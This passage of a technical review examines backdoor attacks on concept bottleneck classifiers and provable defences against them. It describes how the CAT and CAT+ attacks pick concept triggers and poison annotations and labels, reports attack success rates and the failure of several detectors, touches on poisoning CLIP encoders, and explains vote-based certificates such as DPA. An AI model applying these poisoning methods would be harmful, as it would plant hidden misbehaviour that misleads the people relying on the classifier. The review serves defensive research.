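# Provable defences against backdoor attacks on concept-based classifiers: what exists and what is missing

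## What are concept-based classifiers, backdoors and certificates?

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input in two steps. It first predicts a list of properties that people have names for, then predicts the label from that list. Given a photograph of a bird, it might predict "red wings" and "short beak", and from these "cardinal". The standard form is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) introduced the name and revived an older idea so that people could inspect and correct the predicted properties.

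A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, and then it outputs the label the attacker wants. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. Researchers have built certificates against backdoors for several ordinary kinds of classifier, but CBMs have had far less attention. *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CAT, an attack on concepts, noted "a lack of formal or provably effective defense strategies" for CBMs.

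### The two parts of a concept bottleneck model

A CBM is a composition of two functions. The concept encoder *g* maps an input *x* to a vector of concept values, and the label head *f* maps that vector to a label, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The "bottleneck" is that *f* receives only the concept vector. Koh and colleagues also built a CBM that grades knee x-rays for arthritis, which is appealing because a radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value and get a new grade. The encoder is usually much larger than the label head. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a large pretrained image network as *g* and a single linear layer as *f*.

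The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), the usual benchmark for these models, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Annotators marked each image for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, but few papers use all 312. Koh and colleagues kept 112 and, because the annotations are noisy, took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are marked as having black wings, every crow is given that label. Lai and colleagues, in the CAT paper, kept each image's own annotations and selected the 116 attributes that appear in at least 500 images. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, proposes a defence called ConceptGuard and also uses 116 attributes. A concept annotation in these two papers is therefore a row of 116 zeros and ones.

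Tampering is easier to detect in species-level annotations than in image-level ones. Under the majority vote, all crows share one row, so comparing rows with the same label would reveal a tampered one. Image-level rows vary even without tampering, which leaves plenty of noise to hide an attacker's changes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two kinds of annotation agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and that each image had a single annotator.

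Their audit also gives a reason not to take the concept names too literally. Classifiers given only the image-level annotations identified the species at best 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%. The audit uses 37.5% as a rough reference point rather than a ceiling because the annotations are so noisy, but the gap suggests that the outputs of *g* carry information about the species beyond the attributes they are named after.

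Animals with Attributes (AwA), the other dataset that recurs in this literature, has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, and 85 yes-or-no attributes. The CAT paper splits it into 18,652 training images and 18,670 test images.

### Which data each part learns from

Each training example for a CBM consists of an image *x*, a concept annotation *c* and a label *y*. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting *f* and *g* to these examples.

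In independent training, *g* learns to predict *c* from *x*, and *f* learns separately to predict *y* from the annotated *c*. At test time, *f* instead receives the output of *g*, including its mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch between training and testing as one reason independent training tends to perform worse.

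Sequential training removes the mismatch. It fits *g* in the same way, freezes it, runs it over the training images, and fits *f* to the concept values that *g* predicts.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a sum over the training examples:

loss of *f*(*g*(*x*)) against *y* + λ × loss of *g*(*x*) against *c*

λ sets how much weight the concepts get relative to the label. Because the label error propagates back through *f* into *g*, the encoder can adjust its concepts in whatever way improves the final prediction. This helped on CUB, where Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 19.9% for joint training, compared with 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network of the same kind, trained without concepts, had an error of 17.5%.

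For an attack on the training data, what counts is which part of the model a change can reach. The answer follows from the definitions:

| Training regime | A changed image affects | A changed concept annotation affects | A changed label affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | *g* only | *g* and *f* | *f* only |
| Sequential | *g*, and *f* through the outputs of *g* | *g*, and *f* through the outputs of *g* | *f* only |
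| Joint | *g* and *f* | *g* and *f* | *g* and *f* |

Independent training is the only regime in which *f* learns from a fixed table of annotations. An attacker who alters fifty rows of that table changes only those fifty rows of *f*'s training data. Under sequential training, the same fifty alterations change *g*, which can then produce different concept values for every image in the dataset, so *f* may have no untouched rows at all. The CAT experiments used joint training. With independent training, *f* learns from zeros and ones, while in Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint classifiers it learns from *g*'s raw scores, which can be any real number.

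Post-hoc CBMs add a concept layer to a network that somebody has already trained. Label-free CBMs do without human concept annotations.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the taxonomy of attacks that NIST (2025) published, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and the inputs at test time are ordinary ones. In evasion, the attacker leaves training alone and modifies the test input, typically by a change too small for a person to notice. A backdoor attack needs both. The attacker plants the trigger in some training examples and later presents an input that carries it. (NIST also lists control of the training code as a way to plant a backdoor, which no limit on data changes can address.)

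In a CBM the trigger can sit in the image, as a patch of pixels might, or in the concept vector. To plant a concept trigger in CUB, an attacker picks a target class, say "crow", and a set of concepts with a fixed value for each. The number of concepts in the set is the trigger size. The attacker then takes some photographs of other species, overwrites the chosen concepts in their annotations, and relabels them as crows. Lai and colleagues write the operation as

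(*x*, *c*, *y*) → (*x*, *c* ⊕ *c̃*, *y*ₜ)

where *c̃* holds the trigger values, ⊕ means "overwrite these concepts and leave the rest", and *y*ₜ is the target class. The image stays as it was. The share of training examples that the attacker alters is the injection rate. At 5%, a rate used in both the attack paper and the defence paper, an attacker on AwA would alter about 930 of the 18,652 training images.

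A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, where, and by how much. It has to cover images and labels for an ordinary classifier, and also concept annotations for a CBM, so some standard terms fit CBMs poorly. NIST calls an attack "clean-label" if the attacker has no control over the labels of the poisoned examples. In the CAT paper, which concentrates on "dirty-label" attacks, an attack is clean-label if every altered example already belongs to the target class and dirty-label if none does. Under either definition, a clean-label attacker could still rewrite a CBM's concept annotations, so the term can make an attack on a CBM sound more limited than it is.

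A backdoor attack can also change only the training labels, as in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023). Most backdoor attacks alter both images and labels, according to that paper. A threat model that limits only changes to pixels does not cover label-only attacks.

### What a backdoor certificate has to prove

Write *F*(*D*, *x*) for the label that a model gives to input *x* after training on dataset *D*. For a CBM this is *f*(*g*(*x*)) with both parts fitted to *D*. Let *D*′ be the poisoned version of *D*, and *x*′ the triggered version of *x*. There are then four combinations:

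| | Clean input *x* | Triggered input *x*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clean data *D* | *F*(*D*, *x*) | *F*(*D*, *x*′) |
| Model trained on poisoned data *D*′ | *F*(*D*′, *x*) | *F*(*D*′, *x*′) |

The top left cell is the label that the user would have received had there been no attacker. The bottom right cell is the label that the user gets under attack. A backdoor certificate has to prove that they are equal,

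*F*(*D*′, *x*′) = *F*(*D*, *x*),

for every *D*′ and *x*′ that the threat model allows. The obvious way to get from one corner to the other is in two moves. Stability to the training change means that *F*(*D*′, *x*′) = *F*(*D*, *x*′): poisoning makes no difference to the label of the triggered input. Stability to the test change means that *F*(*D*, *x*′) = *F*(*D*, *x*): the trigger makes no difference to a cleanly trained model. Chain the two equations and the full condition follows.

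Neither equation implies the other. For example, a classifier could ignore its training data and apply a handwritten rule that labels a bird a cardinal if the concept "red wings" is present and a crow otherwise. Poisoning cannot affect this classifier, so it is perfectly stable to the training change. But a trigger that sets "red wings" to zero makes it label every cardinal a crow.

A label head trained on clean data might weigh all 116 concepts so evenly that overwriting twenty of them never changes its prediction, which makes it stable to the test change. If the same head is trained on poisoned data, it can learn that this particular combination of twenty values means "crow". The proof of stability still holds for the clean model, but it doesn't cover the poisoned model that was actually deployed.

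A defender can also take the other route through the table, along the bottom row, by certifying the deployed model, whether or not it is poisoned. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that some backdoors work like universal adversarial perturbations, meaning a single small change that misleads a model on almost any input, and that a model with certified resistance to small input changes also resists these backdoors. "Small" here means something like few changed pixels or a short total distance, so the protection does not extend to semantic or physical triggers, such as a real object in the scene. The defender must also still prove the left-hand column, *F*(*D*′, *x*) = *F*(*D*, *x*). If the attacker relabelled enough cardinals as crows, the deployed model may call every cardinal a crow, even when the input changes slightly.

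Published guarantees differ in whether they cover both the training change and the trigger. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a certified defence for ordinary classifiers, requires that a model trained with the backdoor patterns give a triggered input the same label as a model trained without them. The reasoning is that an attacker who gets the same label either way has gained nothing by planting the pattern. That is a sensible goal, but it covers only the training change, because the condition still holds if the trigger misleads the clean model too. The condition in the ConceptGuard paper covers both the training change and the trigger, with a concept vector in place of the image.

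Under the usual kind of threat model, a proof of the full condition also proves both halves. Such a model sets upper limits on the attacker's changes, so it also allows an attacker to leave the training data or the test input untouched. Setting *D*′ = *D* in the full condition gives *F*(*D*, *x*′) = *F*(*D*, *x*), which is stability to the test change. Since *F*(*D*′, *x*′) also equals *F*(*D*, *x*), it equals *F*(*D*, *x*′), which is stability to the training change.

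### Certified accuracy and attack success rate

A certificate guarantees that a label stays the same, and the label may have been wrong to begin with. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also carry a certificate for the attack budget in question. Suppose a model labels ten bird photographs, and the budget is the trigger size:

| Photograph | Correct without an attack? | Largest trigger size the certificate covers |
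|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3 |
| 2, 3 | yes | 2 |
| 4, 5, 6 | yes | 1 |
| 7, 8 | yes | 0 |
| 9 | no | 2 |
| 10 | no | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is 60% for triggers of one concept (photographs 1 to 6), 30% for two concepts (photographs 1 to 3), 10% for three, and zero beyond that. Photograph 9 never counts because its certified prediction is wrong. Photographs 7 and 8 may well survive a real attack, but they don't count because nobody has proved that they will. If the proof is sound, no attack within the budget can push accuracy below the certified figure.

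The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Researchers measure it by running an attack, so a low ASR is evidence only about the attacks they tried. Suppose that none of the ten bird photographs belongs to the target class, and that attacking the model above with one particular two-concept trigger flips one of them to that class. The ASR is 10%, but six of the ten photographs have no certificate at trigger size two, and a better choice of two concepts might flip all six.

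This is the difference between a certified defence and an empirical one, which relies on tests against known attacks. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) turned to certificates because they expected each new empirical defence to be broken soon by an attack designed around it. However, the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) judged certified defences generally weaker in practice than empirical ones. Their guarantees also hold only under their assumptions. In the ten-photograph example, none of the certificates proves anything against an attacker who overwrites four concepts.

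## How are concept-based classifiers backdoored, and do unproven defences stop it?

The main published backdoor attack on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) is CAT, which tampers with concept annotations and class labels together. Lai and colleagues published the current version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026. Their stronger variant, CAT+, reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 93% on bird photographs, but that figure depends heavily on the target class and comes from a test in which the attacker edits the concept vector directly. Researchers have tried several defences without proofs, but most were built for other attacks, so their results provide little evidence about whether CAT can be stopped.

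### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can tamper with a CBM's training images, concept annotations or class labels, or with the pretrained network that many CBMs use as a starting point for the encoder.

The usual backdoor attack on an image classifier adds a patch to some training photographs and relabels them. How well this works on a CBM should depend on how the model is trained. Under independent training, the concept encoder *g* still learns the correct concepts for the patched photographs, so it learns to ignore the patch, and the label head *f* doesn't take images as input. The patch therefore can't affect the predicted label unless the attacker also alters the concept annotations. Under joint training, the patch can affect the label because *g* can learn to encode it in the concept scores.

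Prototype networks, another kind of interpretable classifier, are vulnerable to image triggers. These networks compare parts of an image with typical parts learned in training. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, backdoored one called PIP-Net on photographs of skin lesions and bone x-rays. Their attacker fine-tunes the trained model, which requires more control than altering data, and uses four different small patches placed in random corners. Between 74.6% and 97.3% of triggered images changed class, depending on the dataset and the network.

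The attack could also manipulate the explanation. In one version, the explanation contained much the same prototypes with and without the trigger, and in another it contained misleading ones. Inspecting all the prototypes did not reveal the backdoor, because the images illustrating them contained no triggers. Baniecki and Biecek suggested CBMs as the safer choice, since a person can compare named concepts with the picture. They also wrote that no work existed on backdoors in CBMs, although a first version of the CAT paper was already public.

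Concept annotations are the entry point specific to CBMs. Lai and colleagues argue that they are exposed because they often come from crowd workers or from public sources such as medical checklists. Their attacker can read all the training data and alter a fraction of it, but cannot control the architecture or the training process. This assumption is standard, but it fits crowd work less well than it seems to, because CAT has to change an example's class label as well as its concept annotations. A worker hired to mark wing colours would not normally be able to change the species.

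Jha, Hayase and Oh showed that changing labels alone can be enough to backdoor an ordinary classifier, but there seems to be no test of their method on a CBM.

The pretrained encoder matters most for CBMs built without human annotations. Some of these take their concept values from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes how an attacker can poison a CLIP model by pairing triggered images with a chosen caption. The image encoder then maps any image with the trigger towards that caption and behaves normally on other images. If the caption were "red wings", a CBM built on the encoder would presumably report red wings whenever the trigger appeared, even if the CBM's own training data were clean.

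*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) ties the backdoor to concepts that CLIP represents internally. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a CBM to attack a different model. An attack on a CBM built on a vision-language model is plausible, but none seems to have been published.

### How CAT and CAT+ choose a trigger

CAT picks concepts that have little to do with the target class, on the reasoning that changes to them are harder to notice. To find them, it fits a logistic regression that uses concept annotations to distinguish all the training rows of the target class from an equal number of rows from other classes. It then picks the concepts whose weights are closest to zero. If the target is "crow", the concept "black wings" would get a large weight, so CAT would not pick it.

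Next, CAT sets all the chosen concepts to the rarer value in the dataset (one if most annotations are zeros, zero if most are ones). It then plants this trigger, as described earlier, in randomly chosen rows from other classes. Twenty unusual values will rarely occur together in a clean row, which is presumably why the label head can learn to associate the combination with "crow" and still classify ordinary birds much as before.

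CAT+ does nearly the reverse and looks for concepts with a strong statistical association with the target class. It builds the trigger one concept at a time. For each concept and each of its two possible values, it computes a score

*Z* = (*p* − *p*₀) ÷ [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) ÷ *p*]

where *p*₀ is the share of all training rows that belong to the target class, and *p* is the target class's share among rows in which the concept has that value. (Lai and colleagues define *p* rather loosely, but this is the natural reading.) A CUB species makes up about 0.5% of the data. If the species accounts for 1% of the rows with some value, *Z* is about 0.01, and if it accounts for 5%, *Z* is about 0.45. CAT+ adds the concept and value with the highest score to the trigger, applies the change to its copy of the data, and repeats until the trigger is large enough.

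A defence therefore can't assume that a trigger uses important concepts or that it uses unimportant ones. A CAT+ trigger might also mislead even an unpoisoned model, because its values point towards the target class.

### How often the attack works

Lai and colleagues used triggers made up of 20 of the 116 concepts on CUB and 17 of the 85 on AwA. For the baseline, they chose the trigger concepts at random. Without any attack, the models were 80.70% accurate on CUB and 84.68% on AwA. "Clean accuracy" in the table is the poisoned model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

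| Dataset | Injection rate | ASR, random concepts | ASR, CAT | ASR, CAT+ | Clean accuracy, CAT | Clean accuracy, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2% | 0.36% | 24.36% | 77.65% | 80.39% | 80.26% |
| CUB | 5% | 1.27% | 35.90% | 87.51% | 78.22% | 78.82% |
| CUB | 10% | 5.78% | 59.28% | 93.01% | 75.03% | 75.53% |
| AwA | 2% | 1.58% | 31.43% | 25.32% | 83.00% | 82.87% |
| AwA | 5% | 2.76% | 50.03% | 45.37% | 80.87% | 80.62% |
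| AwA | 10% | 8.96% | 64.80% | 65.32% | 76.13% | 76.99% |

At an injection rate of 2%, CAT+ lowers clean accuracy on CUB by less than half a point, which is too little to notice. At 10%, it lowers clean accuracy by about five points on CUB and nearly eight on AwA. Random triggers lowered it slightly more, to 73.13% on CUB and 72.54% on AwA, so most of the loss probably comes from relabelling a tenth of the training images.

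The attack's success depends on the choice of concepts. Choosing the concepts that vary most across the CUB training set gave an ASR of 12.65% at an injection rate of 10%, while choosing those with the largest influence on the target class's loss gave 76.45%. The attack also works with a different image encoder. With a Vision Transformer, CAT+ reached an ASR of 72.05% on CUB, while clean accuracy fell from 87.30% to 81.48%.

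All the figures so far are for one target class, class 0, which is an easy one to attack. Lai and colleagues also attacked 50 CUB classes, every fourth one, with 20 concepts and an injection rate of 10%. The ASR of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95.11%, and class 0 had the second-highest value. Over the 50 classes, the average ASR was about 34% for CAT+ and about 31% for CAT, and CAT did better on 24 of them, so the large advantage of CAT+ in the table is mostly specific to class 0.

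The best case matters more than the average to an attacker who can choose the target. The attacker can also run both CAT and CAT+ and keep the better trigger, which raises the average over the same 50 classes to about 47%. CAT selects a trigger in a second or two, and CAT+ takes less than 30 seconds for 20 concepts. Finding out which trigger works takes longer, because the attacker would have to train a model on the poisoned data.

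The dependence on the target class also weakens Lai and colleagues' suggestion that CUB is more vulnerable than AwA because its concepts are finer-grained. They compare an ASR of 93.01% on CUB with 65.32% on AwA, but both figures are for class 0. For class 2 of AwA, the ASR at the same settings is about 79% for both methods.

Larger triggers tend to work better, but not always. On CUB, at an injection rate of 10%, CAT+ had an attack success rate of 27% with two concepts, 64% with eight, 39% with fifteen and 93% with twenty. On AwA, at 5%, the rate was 41% with twelve concepts, 6% with fifteen and 45% with seventeen. Some of this variation may be noise, since the tables don't report the spread over repeated runs. Still, a defence that only looks for large triggers would miss two-concept triggers, which succeed about a quarter of the time on CUB.

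### From edited concept vectors to edited images

To measure the ASR in the table, Lai and colleagues ran the encoder on each test image, overwrote the trigger concepts in its output, and passed the edited vector to the label head. This is a reasonable way to find out what the label head has learned, but as they state, an attacker can't do this to a deployed system, which accepts only images.

The gap matters because CAT changes the annotations of training images but not the images themselves. Nothing in a photograph shows that its annotation was tampered with, so the encoder does not learn to associate any particular visual pattern with the trigger. The backdoor stays inactive until someone finds an image that makes the encoder output the trigger's twenty concept values.

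The April 2026 version tests this in Image2Trigger_c, where a separate image generator adds a faint change to a photograph so that the victim's encoder will output the trigger. On the full CUB test set, with class 0 as the target and the strongest CAT+ setting, the attack success rate from image to label was 53.29%, compared with 93.01% when the attacker edited the vector. The altered photographs had a structural similarity of 0.92 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

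This shows that the attack can work through the image, but not how much the backdoor contributes. An attacker who can craft image changes against a particular encoder can already mislead many clean models by ordinary evasion. Running the same altered photographs through a CBM trained on clean data, the top right cell of the four-way table above, *F*(*D*, *x*′), would separate the two effects. If that model also failed on half of the photographs, the poisoning would have added nothing. Lai and colleagues show no such comparison, which would be especially useful for CAT+ because its triggers already point towards the target class.

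### A formula that does not limit the damage

The CAT paper includes an inequality that looks like a limit on what the trigger can do:

accuracy without the trigger − accuracy with the trigger ≤ *p* × average loss of accuracy on a triggered input

In the main text, Lai and colleagues define *p* as the injection rate. At an injection rate of 10%, the right-hand side then can't exceed ten percentage points, because the average loss can't exceed 100%. The measured loss is far greater, at least 68 points for CAT+ on CUB. The poisoned model is 75.5% accurate without the trigger. With the trigger, it assigns 93.0% of the test images from other classes to the target class, so its accuracy on those images is at most 7.0%.

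Appendix D, which derives the inequality, defines *p* differently, as the fraction of data points that carry the trigger. In the test of the attack, every input carries it, so *p* is 1. The inequality then reduces to the average loss being no greater than itself, which is true of any model under any attack.

The same appendix proposes a lower bound on the ASR, which is the loss of accuracy divided by the error rate without the trigger. For the experiment above, that gives 68.5 ÷ 24.5, or an ASR of at least 280%, so the bound can't be right. The experiments do support the paper's informal point that higher injection rates tend to do more damage, but defenders can't rely on either formula.

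### Can a defender spot the backdoor?

Lai and colleagues still wrote in the April 2026 version of their paper that provable defences were missing, even though mostly the same team had released ConceptGuard, a defence with a theorem, in November 2024. The CAT paper contains an early form of ConceptGuard's idea, which cut the attack success rate of CAT+ from about 90% to between 17% and 43% in one setting.

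They also tried Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for detecting backdoors in image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest image pattern that makes the classifier assign inputs to that class. A backdoored class should need an unusually small pattern, because a shortcut to it already exists. The method scores each class by how far its pattern's size is from the median and treats a score above 2 as suspicious.

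Lai and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on one CUB model that they had backdoored with CAT, using an injection rate of 10% and a trigger size of 20. The true target, class 0, scored 1.04 and was not flagged. Neural Cleanse instead flagged classes 16 and 44, neither of which was the target.

Neural Cleanse's failure to flag CAT is weak evidence that CAT is hard to detect, because it searches for a pattern in the image and CAT doesn't put one there. The pattern Neural Cleanse found for class 0 was slightly larger than the median. A fairer test would search concept vectors for the smallest set of concept values that makes the model assign every bird to one class. A concept vector, with 116 entries, is also a far smaller space to search than a photograph.

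Human inspection did not work well either. Three computer-vision experts each looked at 60 concept vectors from CUB, half of them with a trigger, and tried to pick out the tampered ones. Their F1 scores were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. (F1 combines the share of flagged vectors that were tampered with and the share of tampered vectors that were flagged; 1 is perfect.) Flagging all 60 vectors would score 0.667, just below the best expert's score. GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored between 0.605 and 0.652 in three runs.

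But the experts had a harder task than a real auditor would. They were instructed not to rely on the photographs or the class labels, so they could not compare the concepts with the picture, which is the check Baniecki and Biecek had in mind. They also had to cope with honest errors. One complained afterwards that many of the data seemed mislabelled anyway, which fits what Saralajew and colleagues found in their audit of CUB. People reading one row at a time are also poor at noticing that the same twenty values recur in many rows, which a short program could find easily.

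An even simpler check is to count the labels. CUB's images are split roughly evenly among 200 species, so each species has about 0.5% of them. If an attacker relabels 10% of the training set as crows, the crow share rises from 0.5% to about 10.5%, which is 21 times its normal level. At an injection rate of 2%, it is still five times its normal level. On AwA, which has 50 classes, a rate of 10% makes the target class about six times the average size.

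A defender who expects classes of equal size would notice this immediately, but one whose classes naturally vary in size might not. An attacker could also use a lower injection rate. At 1%, which triples the number of crows, CAT+ with twenty concepts still reached an ASR of 57.70% on class 0.

Some methods try to remove a backdoor after training. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (ICCV 2025) uses concept-based ideas to clean ordinary image networks. These networks have no concept annotations to poison, so success on them would not show whether the method can remove a CAT trigger.

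### Training a model to resist small changes

Another approach is to make the model's outputs harder to change. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks that slightly change a test image so that the CBM reports the wrong concepts but keeps the same label. In its knee x-ray example, the model reports a bone spur that isn't there while the arthritis grade stays the same, which could lead to needless treatment.

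Their defence is adversarial training. An inner loop searches for a small image change that makes the predicted concepts as wrong as possible, and an outer loop trains the model to predict the annotated concepts despite that change. They combined this with a schedule that trains only the encoder for the first half of training and the whole model for the second half.

On CUB, attackers could erase 66% of the targeted concepts from a jointly trained CBM, but only 23% after adversarial training. On the knee x-rays, the figure fell from 62% to 1%. These improvements are large, but they come without a proof, and the experiments covered only test-time attacks. The defence also assumes that the training data is clean. If an attacker has tampered with the annotations, adversarial training trains the encoder to reproduce the tampered values more consistently.

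The bottleneck itself does not seem to make a classifier stable. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) compared a CBM with a standard classifier on CUB and RIVAL-10, a second image dataset, under random noise and changes that flip concepts. The CBM's labels were less robust than the standard classifier's. Its concept values were fairly stable by comparison, even when the test flipped up to ten concepts, so small changes in the concepts can change the label.

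Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, proposed a defence called SPECTRA that works on the label head. It tries to increase the smallest change to a concept vector that alters the label, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. For a linear label head this distance has an exact formula. Each class has a weight vector *w* and a score, and the head picks the class with the highest score. The shortest change that closes the gap between the current class *y* and another class *t* has length

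(score of *y* − score of *t*) ÷ ‖*w*ᵧ − *w*ₜ‖

and the smallest of these values over all other classes is the distance to the nearest change of label. SPECTRA adds a term to the training loss that rewards large distances. Sridhar tested it on 15 species from CUB with all 312 attributes:

| Weight of the stability term | Accuracy | Reported smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
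| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

At the setting Sridhar recommends, the value is 14.30 and accuracy stays within 2.2% of the baseline. In the row where the value exceeds 4,200, accuracy falls by more than ten points. Sridhar's summary combines the two rows, reporting a rise from 0.46 to over 4,200 with accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline.

The larger figure, 4,249, also can't be the head's average distance to the nearest change of label. Each of the 312 concept values lies between 0 and 1, so no two concept vectors are more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. A head that is right about 61.6% of photographs from 15 species must use more than one label, so every concept vector is within that distance of one with a different label. The reported number may describe changes towards a class that the head almost never predicts, since the formula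 grows without limit as the two weight vectors become alike.

Even a believable measurement would not be a certificate, which must prove that no change below a stated length succeeds. An attack that succeeds with a change of length 14 proves only that the smallest successful change is *at most* 14. One of Sridhar's two attack formulas gives a change that satisfies all the class boundaries at once, but generally not the shortest such change, so its length can overstate how safe the model is. The average length can also be high even when a tiny change would flip many inputs.

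Sridhar also argues that making attacks harder in concept space provably makes them harder in the image, but this does not follow. Suppose an encoder copies one pixel into concept A and passes on only a tenth of another pixel as concept B. Moving A by 1 takes a pixel change of 1, while moving B by 0.5 takes a pixel change of 5, so the larger concept change needs the smaller pixel change. A weaker statement does hold. If the encoder can stretch distances by at most a factor *L*, a concept change of length *d* needs an image change of at least *d*/*L*. To use this bound, a defender needs a proven value of *L* for the actual encoder, and for a deep network that value may be so large that the guarantee is worthless.

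The exact formula could support a real certificate for the label head alone. Overwriting twenty concepts moves a concept vector by at most √20, or about 4.5. If a photograph's concept vector is more than 4.5 from the nearest point where the label changes, no twenty-concept trigger can change the label that this head gives it. But the certificate covers only the trigger, and the poisoning may already have changed the label.

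## How can voting among separately trained models give a guarantee?

Suppose a defender splits the training data into fifty parts, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every input. An attacker who alters one training row can influence only one vote. If the winning label leads by enough votes, a few altered rows can't change the result, whatever they contain.

Several of the main certificates against data poisoning rely on this count. A backdoor certificate must also limit the effect of a trigger in the test input, which the count alone can't do because the trigger reaches all fifty models at once. Splitting the features among the models, instead of the rows, also limits the trigger's effect, but the standard proof then assumes that the attacker doesn't change the training labels.

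### From a vote count to a proof

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this count into a certificate. Their method, DPA for short, splits the training rows into *k* parts, trains one model on each, and outputs the label with the most votes. Assume for now that every row has a permanent number that determines its part, and that the attacker can rewrite rows but not add or remove any. Call the winning label A and the runner-up B. The proof has four steps:

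1. An altered row sits in one part. The other *k* − 1 models train on exactly the data they would have had anyway, so their votes stay the same.
2. The affected model may do anything. The worst case is that it switches from A to B, which takes one vote from A and gives one to B, so the gap shrinks by two.
3. Altering *r* rows affects at most *r* models, so the gap shrinks by at most 2*r*.
4. A therefore still wins if 2*r* is smaller than the gap. If ties go to A, it also wins when 2*r* equals the gap.

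Take 50 models, of which 34 vote for A, 12 for B and four for other labels. The gap is 22. Eleven altered rows can bring the count to 23 votes each, so the label survives eleven altered rows if ties go to A, but only ten if ties go to B. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the label with the smaller index, which gives the formula

certified number of changes = ⌊(votes for A − votes for B − *t*) ÷ 2⌋

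where *t* is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The defender computes this for every rival label and keeps the smallest result.

The proof does not depend on what the attacker writes into the altered rows, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. The proof does need training to be repeatable, because its first step assumes that the same data always produces the same model. Neural networks normally start from random weights and read their data in random order, so Levine and Feizi sort the rows in each part and fix the random seed.

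### When one altered row counts twice

Assigning rows to parts by row number fails if the attacker can also insert or delete rows. Deleting the first row would shift every later row into a different part, and every model might change. Levine and Feizi instead assign each row by a hash, a fixed calculation on the row's content. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by *k*, and use the remainder as the part number. Adding or removing rows then leaves all the other rows in the same parts.

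The drawback is that altering a row can now move it from one part to another, so a single alteration can change two votes. DPA's certificate therefore counts insertions and deletions, and an altered row counts as one of each. In the example, the label is safe against eleven insertions or deletions (if ties go to A) but only five alterations, since six could flip twelve votes.

CAT doesn't change the image, so assigning rows to parts by a hash of the image avoids the double count. Each altered row stays in its original part and can change only one vote.

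Levine and Feizi use a similar method against attackers who can change only labels. They sort the training images and assign each one to a part by its position in the sorted list, so changing labels can't move an image to a different part. Because these attackers can't change the images, every model can also learn from all the images without labels, and use only the labels from its own part.

The table compares the two versions on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object) and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs of 43 types). The median certificate is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

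| Dataset and number of parts | Accuracy, general version | Median certificate, insertions or deletions | Accuracy, label-only version | Median certificate, label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 44.52% | none | 89.02% | 392 |
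| GTSRB, 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 97.09% | 25 |
| GTSRB, 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 96.76% | 50 |

No certificate can exceed *k*/2, so larger certificates need more parts, but more parts leave each model with less training data. With 250 parts, a CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time. In the label-only version, models are right 86% of the time with the same number of parts, because they have already learned what the images look like.

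The general certificates are very small on the harder datasets. Nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The CAT+ attack alters more than fifty times that share at an injection rate of 1%, the lowest mentioned above, and datasets with concept annotations are usually smaller than CIFAR-10. The label-only figures are more encouraging because CAT, like a label-only attack, leaves the images clean. A version for CBMs would have to treat both the concept annotations and the labels as untrusted.

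### Larger certificates from better counting

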